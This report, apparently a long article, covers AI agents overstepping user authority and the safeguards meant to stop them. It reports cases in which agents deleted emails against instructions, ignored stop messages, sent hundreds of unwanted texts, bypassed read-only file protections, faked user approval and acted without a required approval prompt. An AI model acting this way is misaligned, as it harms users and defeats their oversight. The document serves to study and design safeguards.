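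The software around the model seems to matter more. On the full 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. Rates for all three models ranged from 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands, while rates in the three more permissive programs ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks than Claude Code, 74.8% against 69.9%, although its figures leave out runs that ran out of time. The programs differ in other ways too, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

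Lim and Neo's audits, which also cover only coding, suggest that models sometimes treat a limit as a fault to repair. In one test, the agent needed to edit a file that someone had made read-only. The three models each worked around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. When the researchers added a written rule against changing such files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it 13 times. Across all 900 audits, average overreach scores were low, between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and in most sessions the agents did what they had been asked.

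The study by Zhang and colleagues, from October 2026, is closer to everyday messaging. Only 32 of its 286 tasks are about software, and the rest cover nine other areas, including personal life, office work, travel and health care. The researchers started with 44 reported cases of agents exceeding their instructions and then varied them. In their opening example, a user called Emily asks which emails in her inbox she could archive or delete. Her agent gives her the list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional emails. She loses nothing important, but the agent acted when she had only asked for advice.

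Zhang and colleagues ran every task with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, in three agent programs and at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. Runs that completed the task were about as likely to include an unauthorised action, at 19.1%.

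The researchers conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to take unauthorised action in one of them. This estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary use, because they built every task around a situation that could lead an agent to overstep, and 118 of the tasks include a planted malicious instruction. But the estimate may also miss some unauthorised actions, because the researchers counted only those they had listed in advance. The comparisons within the study are more informative than the overall rate.

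One of them supports treating ordinary mistakes as a separate problem. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs when the pressure came from an everyday source, such as a vague instruction or a tempting item next to the right one, and in 17.6% when it came from a malicious instruction. Developers may have trained models to be suspicious of attacks without making them equally careful about what the user meant.

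An agent that weighed its mistakes sensibly would overstep less often when doing so would cause more damage. On 91 matched pairs, the agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorised action caused direct harm, such as a privacy breach or a financial loss, and in 20.8% when it didn't. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped clearly less often when the action caused direct harm. Extra reasoning made no difference overall, with agents overstepping in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

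Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. They consulted the user in 31.8% of runs overall, Claude Sonnet 5 most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). The study can't show that asking prevented mistakes, since agents may already be more careful in the runs where they stop to ask. And 14.0% is still high, given that the user in these tests was an AI model instructed to refuse every unauthorised action the agent proposed. An agent can ask about one step and then go too far on another, and a real user would not refuse so reliably.

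## Why an instruction to ask first can fail

The simplest way to make an agent consult its user is to tell it, "Ask me before you delete or send anything." Agents usually follow this instruction, but unlike an approval gate, it works only if it is still in the context window when the agent is about to act, and only if the model obeys it.

Users may not be able to tell whether an agent has only been instructed to ask first or is also blocked from acting without approval. In both cases, the agent proposes something, the user says yes, and the agent does it. The difference shows only when the agent tries to act without asking, which may not happen for weeks.

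### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue found that telling an AI agent to ask first can fail. She directs research at Meta on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. According to Fortune (2026), the incident made her the most talked about person at the company for a day.

Yue had been trying OpenClaw on a small test inbox, where it had worked well for weeks. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces her screenshot of the chat, in which the agent announces a "nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox from before 15 February that is not on its own list of emails to keep. Yue posted the screenshot on 23 February, so the deletions could include emails little more than a week old.

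At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut down all the processes there. According to the agent's later account, it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

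Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software replaces earlier conversation with a summary, and that her instruction was lost in the process. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI failures, attributes this explanation to her, and nobody seems to have published logs that would confirm it. Yue also left another possibility open. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

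The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The reply suggests that the instruction was not lost, but it is weak evidence, because Yue's question repeated the instruction and the agent could have just agreed with her. Her stop messages are stronger evidence against her explanation, because she had sent them within the previous few minutes and an earlier compaction could not have removed them. Lost text may explain why the deletions began, but it probably doesn't explain why they continued.

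### How a summary loses an instruction

Compaction lets an agent keep working after the conversation has nearly filled its context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90 to 95% of the limit. The software then has a model summarise the work so far, clears the conversation from the window, and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information discarded in compaction no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session. If that includes the instruction to ask first, the user may not realise it, because they can still see the instruction in their chat app.

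A summary of a long conversation has to leave out nearly everything. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models compacted conversations of about 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel, into summaries that averaged between roughly 350 and 860 tokens, or about a page.

An instruction to wait is especially easy to lose in a summary. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it needs the user's rules only to continue *correctly*. The agent can reread a forgotten email in the mailbox, but the rule existed only in the conversation. Suppose an agent has gone through 300 emails and picked out 120 as rubbish. A fair summary of its progress would be "Clearing out the inbox; 120 emails identified for deletion; continue from email 301", but without the rule to wait, this also reads like an order to delete them.

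Wang and colleagues tested this with an experiment modelled on Yue's report. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool had no approval gate. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a message such as "Keep going", which did not authorise any deletion. They continued each of 20 compacted conversations with five versions of that message, for 100 sessions in all.

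The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had left out the rule, but in only two of the 25 where the summary had kept it. This supports the mechanism Yue proposed, although it can't show what happened on her computer. The 30% is a rough figure because all the sessions came from 20 summaries by one model.

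The researchers then reran the same sessions, this time repeating the rule in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation but called the delete tool at the same time, which was possible because a question in the chat doesn't block tool calls. It eventually removed eight emails.

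### Which rules survive

Real users' rules fare better than that, but some kinds are lost more often than others. Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions, extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and had a model check which ones the next summary kept. The summaries kept 81%. They lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. If email is similar, an agent would usually remember to sort the newsletters but would more often forget to show the user the list first.

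Long sessions make this worse, because each new summary draws on the last one and nothing restores a lost rule. In one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, the task came with three rules against cheating. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73. Some of the agents had begun cheating before the first summary, though, and an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little reason to write it down.

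In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later had the user request exactly what the rule prohibited. No model broke the rule while it was still in view. After compaction, which replaces earlier messages with a summary, the models broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so the average is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use.

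In a smaller comparison of three models, the rate did not rise when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that many programs preserve through compaction. It rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was an instruction from the user, and by 45 when it was an entry in memory. GLM-5.1's good result also depended on its own summaries. It broke the rule in 7% of runs when it continued from a summary it had written, and in 53% when it continued from one DeepSeek had written.

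The obvious fix is to keep the user's rules outside the text that the software compacts and add them back each time. When Chen did this, violations fell to zero, with about 47 extra tokens. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each of the user's messages and keep a running list of standing rules, and more than 90% of the rules they had planted survived. Both fixes add little overhead, so there seems little reason for a messaging agent not to have one. But they only help keep the rule in the model's context, and the model doesn't always follow it, as the 13 sessions with unauthorised deletions show. OpenClaw's agent told Yue afterwards that it had saved her instruction to memory as a hard rule, but it might not follow that rule either.

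### Chris Boyd's 500 messages

In another OpenClaw incident, at the end of January 2026, software engineer Chris Boyd set up the agent to send him a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Boyd called the software "dangerous" and changed its code himself. The published accounts of this incident mention neither an instruction to ask first nor a compaction.

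OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that the tool was "simply not done yet" and was for technically skilled people who understood the risks. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reports the incident and his reply but gives no technical explanation of what went wrong.

Because the cause is unknown, it is impossible to say whether a better instruction would have helped. A simple check in the software would have helped whatever the cause. A limit of 20 messages a day requires no judgement from the model and would have cut the 500 messages to a number that was only annoying. A list of permitted recipients would have prevented messages to random contacts.

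### Four kinds of enforcement

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions and tries out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. It sorts enforcement into seven categories, four of which matter most for messaging.

| What enforces the rule | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own compliance | Nothing | The rule leaves the context window, or the model doesn't follow it |
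| An automatic reviewer | A second judgement before the action | The reviewer misjudges, perhaps without the user knowing that it decided |
| Fixed rules in ordinary code | The same answer every time, for every action the code checks | The rule overlooks a case, or the action takes a route the code doesn't check |
| A prompt to the user | No action behind the gate without the user's approval | The user approves without reading, or isn't there to answer |

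Twelve of the 21 proposals use fixed rules, and three of those also ask the user. The commercial agents relied much more on asking, and four of the five asked at least some of the time. Their protection therefore depended on how carefully people read the prompts, which researchers have tested in user trials.

### One message at a fixed-rule gate

Suppose a user lets an agent text five family members without asking, wants to approve messages to anyone else, and allows at most 20 messages a day. The agent decides to text Priya, who isn't family.

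1. The model produces a tool call containing the tool's name ("send message"), Priya's number and the text.
2. The gate, a short program outside the model, looks up the user's rules for that tool.
3. It counts the day's messages. This is the ninth, so the limit doesn't apply.
4. It compares Priya's number with the five family numbers, finds no match, and holds the call.
5. The user sees a card with Priya's name and the exact text, and approves it.
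6. The gate releases that call and no other. If the model changes a word, the new version is a new call and goes back to step 2.
7. The messaging software sends the text, and the result goes back to the model.

The gate doesn't read the conversation, so compaction can't remove its rules and the model's arguments can't affect its decisions. OpenClaw has such a gate for terminal commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer directly. According to OpenClaw, the gate can block all commands, allow only those on a list, or allow everything, and a setting on an individual command can only make the check stricter.

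A gate like this is limited by what it can detect about an action. It can compare phone numbers, but it would allow both "Running late" and "OK, you can have it for $10" if they were sent to a permitted number. It could search messages for the user's exact address, but it would still allow "the flat above the bakery".

A gate also has to cover every route to the same result. The screenshot shows Yue's agent running terminal commands, so a rule about a "delete email" tool would not have stopped it. OpenClaw's security guide warns of a similar gap in one of its blocklists, which checks the names of commands but not the text inside them. In May 2026 the guide also described running commands without approval prompts as the usual setting and called this "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate choice about the user experience. It is unclear whether that was already the default in February, but nothing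 in Yue's screenshot suggests that a gate held up any of the commands.

That default avoids repeated interruptions. Yue's agent also used terminal commands to search her mail, 20 emails at a time, so a gate that asked about every command would have needed her approval many times before the first deletion. A better gate would allow searches and stop deletions, but someone has to write the rule that distinguishes them.

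Few users will want to do that. Six of the proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey let people write their rules in ordinary language, and some of these have an AI model translate them into exact ones. The code may then faithfully apply a wrong translation. A user who writes "don't text people from work in the evening" has to hope that the model identified the right people and the right hours. Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 proposals combined low effort, formally defined rules and enforcement by fixed code.

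### The case for automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer avoids most of this work. It can read a message for meaning, so it can distinguish a routine answer from an accepted offer even if the user foresaw neither. It doesn't get tired after 40 messages, and it interrupts the user much less. If the software gives it the user's rules again with each action, the rules won't lose their effect over a long session.

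But the reviewer is also a model, so its answer can be wrong. A reviewer that works from the same messages as the agent can misread them in the same way, which may be why Meta's Sentinel didn't stop Muse during the keyboard sale. A reviewer may therefore catch many clumsy errors but miss the plausible ones, which an agent is most likely to make.

Michael and Roesner mainly object that users can't see the reviewer at work. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, each permission had three settings, "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". The researchers connected a Gmail account created for the study, set the creation of drafts to "Needs approval", and asked Claude for an email. Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log marked the request as needing no approval, and when the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They first saw this during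 tests in late May and early June 2026, reproduced it at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

The inference was reasonable, since the researchers had asked for an email and a draft reaches nobody until someone sends it. Many users would find a prompt at that point silly. But users who chose "Needs approval" had been told they would get one. Those who chose it because they didn't trust the agent's judgement were still relying on that judgement, and the only stricter setting blocked drafts altogether. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handled this better by having a separate switch for its automatic reviewer. The reviewer was off by default, but turning it on applied it to every tool in the session.

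ChatGPT's protections depended on the mode. In ordinary chat, it required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT operates a browser on a remote computer, they found no permission settings. It opened Gmail there without asking for permission, although the same access needed permission in chat. Requiring permission for one way into a mailbox gives little protection if the agent can reach the same mailbox another way.

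These products change quickly, and the findings describe them as they were in mid-2026. OpenAI's help pages have since described rules for when ChatGPT asks first, which users can change, so at least the chat findings may be out of date.

### Why a stop command needs its own path

Yue's stop messages had the same weakness as her original instruction, because both worked only if the model read and followed them. A message sent while an agent is working has no effect until the model next reads its context window. Until then, any command already running continues, and a single command can delete many emails. Even after reading "Do not do that", the model can misinterpret "that" or fail to comply.

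A proper stop command bypasses the model. The software that receives the user's message recognises the command, ends the run and blocks any further tool calls. OpenClaw already had such a command in February. PC Gamer reproduces a reply to Yue on X which said that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task, though she might have had to send it several times if more tasks were queued. Yue had sent "STOP OPENCLAW", but the software seems to have accepted only an exact phrase, so it would have passed her message to the model as conversation.

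OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, along with stop words in several other languages, in a test version numbered for 24 February, the day after her post. The release notes don't mention her. By October, OpenClaw's *FAQ* also listed "stop don't do anything", so all three of her messages would now end a run.

The phrase must still be the whole message, so a request like "Tell Priya to stop by at six" doesn't shut the agent down. But "Stop deleting my emails" doesn't either, because it isn't on the list. Since a mistaken stop usually delays the agent by a few seconds and a missed one can let it delete an inbox, it would make sense to accept far more phrases. A button would be better still, because a panicking user wouldn't have to find the right words.

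OpenClaw has a broader remedy, an "interrupt" mode that few people will know to switch on. By default, an ordinary message sent during a run only guides the agent at its next step. In interrupt mode, any new message ends the current run and starts a fresh one, so Yue's first question, about what the agent was doing, would have ended the run. This mode makes conversation during a task more awkward, but that seems acceptable for an agent that can delete or send mail.

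Even now, there is no separate path for ending a process that the agent has left running in the background. The *FAQ* advises the user to ask the agent to end it. If the agent no longer follows instructions, the user has to go to the computer, as Yue did.

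## Whether people catch mistakes when asked to approve

An approval gate holds a message back even if the agent has lost or ignored its instructions, but it relies on the user to notice mistakes. The earlier calculation of when to ask assumed, for illustration, that a user approves half of an agent's wrong actions. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, people let through between a quarter and two thirds of the mistakes, depending on the task and what the screen showed.

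### Three ways to supervise an agent

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervise an agent through a simulated day in August 2026. The agent sorted their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their trip plans in the evening. Of its 18 actions, 11 were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

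Each person used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, an automatic reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, had referred ten actions to the user, including all seven cases of overreach, and let the other eight run. In the third, people set their own rules before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

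Rules seem likely to protect people best, because they can decide calmly in advance. In this experiment they protected people least.

| | Approve each action | Automatic reviewer | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

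After Yan adjusted for the particular actions and their order, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking people to approve each action. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of differences that fit the data, runs from 8.1 to 32.1 points. The rules blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer, with an interval from 3.2 to 25.8. A stricter test that allows for the number of comparisons supports the first difference but not quite the second. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every design, so people in the first two groups weren't refusing everything.

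Yan first assigned people to the designs at random but later recruited more people only for the rules group, which could have skewed the comparison. Without the late recruits, the gaps were slightly wider, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but the rules group had only 16 people.

### Why the rules blocked less

The 35 people wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask" rules that left the decision for later, 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "allow" rules. The agent attempted 245 acts of overreach. The "never" rules stopped 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules sent 199 back to the user. Users approved 133 of those, so they had personally approved most of the 148 acts that went ahead.

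The number of "ask" rules explains only part of the difference, because people in the first design had to decide about everything and still blocked more. The rule-writers also approved overreach more often when asked, and this was true for all seven actions. If they had approved it at the first design's 40% rate, their rules would have blocked about 61% of it, much the same as the first design.

| Overreach, approved when the agent asked | Approve each action | Automatic reviewer | User's own rules |
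|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Counting the phone call as a mistake seems harsh, since most people would be glad of it. Leaving it out lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61% but doesn't change their order. Some of the other approvals may have been sensible too. A user who says yes to travel insurance has authorised it, even if it wasn't part of the original job, so Yan measured whether people held the agent to its task, not whether they regretted the result. But some approvals contradicted what people had said before the simulated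 day, when all participants answered questions about similar actions. The agent later asked rule-writers 56 times about a kind of overreach that the same person had said it should never do, and they approved 24 of those requests.

Approval fatigue doesn't explain why the rule-writers were more lenient, because they saw fewer prompts than the people who approved each action. Part of the difference in the table arises because ten of the 35 rule-writers had banned the agent from reading private information, so the 74% for private messages leaves out the people most likely to refuse. This omission can't explain the overall gap, because the figure for overreach blocked includes everything their bans stopped.

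Yan's data don't show why this happened. Perhaps people who had just written rules thought they had already dealt with the dangerous cases, and assumed that anything they were asked to approve was fairly safe. If so, "ask" may be a worse choice than it looks. Both of the agent's attempts to read private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate, but 23 of the 35 users chose "ask". They couldn't have known this in advance, and "ask" must have seemed the careful option. Participants also reported a high sense of control in all three designs, so how much control users feel is a poor measure of how well a design protects them.

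### Matching tools to rules

A rule such as "never delete anything" works only if something recognises which tools delete. Yan sorted the experiment's 18 actions by hand so that sorting errors could not affect the results. A real product would have to sort thousands of tools automatically. Yan separately built and tested a classifier to do this, again with Claude Sonnet 5. It reads a tool's name, description and expected inputs, and labels what the tool can do.

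Three people labelled 120 tools. On the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the classifier's main label matched theirs 90% of the time and its full set of labels matched 69% of the time. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Referring doubtful cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. Most of the misses remained because the classifier had labelled those tools with high confidence.

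Yan deliberately included many ambiguous tools, so the error rate for common ones may be lower. The classifier gave ten clear tools the same labels in all ten runs, but its action labels for five of ten difficult tools varied between runs. It also did much better than keyword matching. Yan still considers it too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own. A more basic limitation for messages is that it labels the tool without access to the individual message, so every message counts as "send".

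### What a simulated day leaves out

Nobody in the experiment could lose money or embarrass themselves in front of a friend, and people may be less careful with imaginary insurance than with their own $12. On the other hand, Yan had told them to supervise the assistant as they would a new one, and more than a third of its actions were overreach, so they had much more reason to stay alert than a user whose agent oversteps once a month. The session took about 11 minutes, so it can't show how attention changes after weeks of prompts.

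The four categories were also very broad. A user might have written "never message my landlord without me" but not "never send anything". Narrower rules could have settled more decisions in advance, but the experiment didn't test them.

### Doctors checking drafted replies

People who check an agent's messages have to spot the problems in text that is mostly fine. Doctors already do this when AI drafts their replies to patients. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors.

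The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, though 75% of the group considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error in it.

This was also a simulation, with fictional patients. Unlike these doctors, a user checking a text to a friend knows the life it describes, and would probably notice at once if a draft mentioned a partner who had moved out. But the doctors were experts, they had the full text in front of them, and their only task was editing replies. If they missed this much, a user who glances at a phone between meetings can hardly be a reliable check.

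### Approval fatigue in real use

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after receiving many. It can also lead people to turn the requests off, and Michael and Roesner warn that it can lead them to grant more permission than they need to.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Missing or poorly informed review by the user played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. In one example, a user asks OpenAI's Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt shows a dense line of code that checks for the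 file, edits it and searches the result, along with an option to stop being asked about that editing command altogether.

These reports can't show how common the problem is, because people rarely post about an agent that worked. They also don't show why those 80 users had turned approval off. Zhong and colleagues attribute it to the hundreds of prompts in a session, which is plausible, but some users may just have been in a hurry.

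A better way to look for fatigue is to follow the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Their average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

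The agents' code may have improved during those seven months, in which case the reviewers were right to become more lenient. But better code doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly, so they could show that reviewers became more lenient but not that they missed more mistakes.

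Clinicians have faced a similar problem for longer. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 clinicians responded to more than a million automatic reminders about patient care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% with every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time, which suggests that time alone matters less.

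A tired doctor who dismisses a reminder and a tired user who approves an action are both choosing the quickest way to get on with their work. The findings come from comparing clinicians, not from an experiment, so those with more reminders may have differed in other ways. Still, they suggest that a messaging agent should above all avoid asking the same thing twice. They also fit with Yan's finding that 18 varied prompts in a few minutes did not produce obvious fatigue.

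In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They conclude that a permission system shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Software that learns from a user's habits could otherwise count forty careless taps as a sign of trust.

Watching the agent work is no easier. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised agents on web pages with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked in the company's favour. Supervision helped the agents avoid more of these tricks, but it narrowed people's attention and took more mental effort.

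### Whether asking more can be less safe

If every prompt uses up some attention, an agent that asks about everything could end up with a worse check than one that asks less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works through this idea with a simulation. Software gives each of 125 coding actions a risk score and refers those above a threshold to a simulated person. This person catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, *C*. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20%:

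reliability after *n* requests = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

If *C* is 25, the person catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th request and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Raising the threshold lets more dangerous actions run without review, but it leaves the person less tired when reviewing the rest. Turan looks for the threshold that best balances these two effects.

| Requests before fatigue sets in (*C*) | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
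|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, reviewing everything is less safe than reviewing about two thirds. But Turan acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real people. The model also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Yan's participants approved 40% of the overreach within their first 18 prompts. In Yan's experiment, the design that asked about everything blocked the most. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since 18 prompts may be too few for fatigue to set in. Turan's model is a good reason to look for the point where asking more starts to do harm, but it can't reliably locate that point.

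Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, besides getting tired, people who rely on automation gradually lose the knowledge they need to supervise it. Their position paper reports no new measurements but builds on decades of automation research, including Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

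The argument applies fairly well to messages. Someone who has let an agent handle their mail for three months no longer knows what their friends have written, so they may not notice that a reply refers to the wrong holiday. Some of the proposed remedies, such as rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue, are meant for organisations and are little help to one person. Others, such as making people slow down at important decisions, could work in a messaging app, but they use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

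### What the prompt shows

People can't catch a mistake if the approval prompt doesn't show it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of 59 papers and 21 products, found that most approval prompts in commercial use show a raw command on a single line. Some show only "Allow this action?" with no context.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much additional information helps. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file. A malicious instruction in a document caused the agent's error,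 but the user would face the same difficulty if the agent had misunderstood the request.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them harmful, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
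| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, users could read in a sentence above the buttons that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The prompt also included the user's instruction word for word, but no warning that the agent had broken it, so people still had to compare the two themselves.

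People shown more information clearly approved fewer harmful requests, but the benefit of the final step, from the log to the combined statement, is uncertain. After adjustment, the statement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, and only 20 people used each version. The statement made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests when half of all the requests they saw were harmful.

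These results may help explain Yan's. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, with the amount, recipient or data involved, but they did not repeat what the user had asked for. A user who sees "Read your private messages" has to remember that the task was to plan a trip.

### Two prompts for the same message

The same approach can improve the prompt for an ordinary text message. Suppose the user has said "Sort out the replies I owe", and the agent is about to send a new address to Sam, who asked for it two years ago. A prompt could read "Reply to Sam? Allow / Deny". This is short and accurate, but it would lead many people to approve a message they haven't seen. A more useful prompt would contain the following.

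| Part of the prompt | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Sam Reed, mobile number ending 482. Nobody else. |
| Full text | "Hi Sam, we've moved! The new address is 14 Mill Lane. Come and see us soon." |
| The user's request | "Sort out the replies I owe", today at 9:10 |
| The record behind it | Sam's text of 9 November 2024: "Send me your new address when you move." |
| What the agent inferred | That Sam still needs the address, because the agent found no reply in Messages. That 14 Mill Lane is your home, from a delivery notice dated 12 May 2026. |
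| Effect | Gives your home address to this number. |
| Choices | Send, edit, already told Sam, don't send |

The first two rows have the most direct support. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, harmful approvals fell from 55.0% to 43.3% when people were shown the exact details of an action, although the groups were small. A user also needs at least the full text to judge a message, though the doctors in Biro's study show that it isn't enough. Showing the user's request has some support too, but Hossain and colleagues added it together with the log of earlier steps, so they can't tell which of the two helped.

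The line describing the message's effect is closest to their combined statement, which may help but needs a larger trial. The line could be most useful for mistakes that don't show in the wording. In the earlier example of the email to three lawyers, "Each lawyer will see who else is bidding" would have pointed to the problem.

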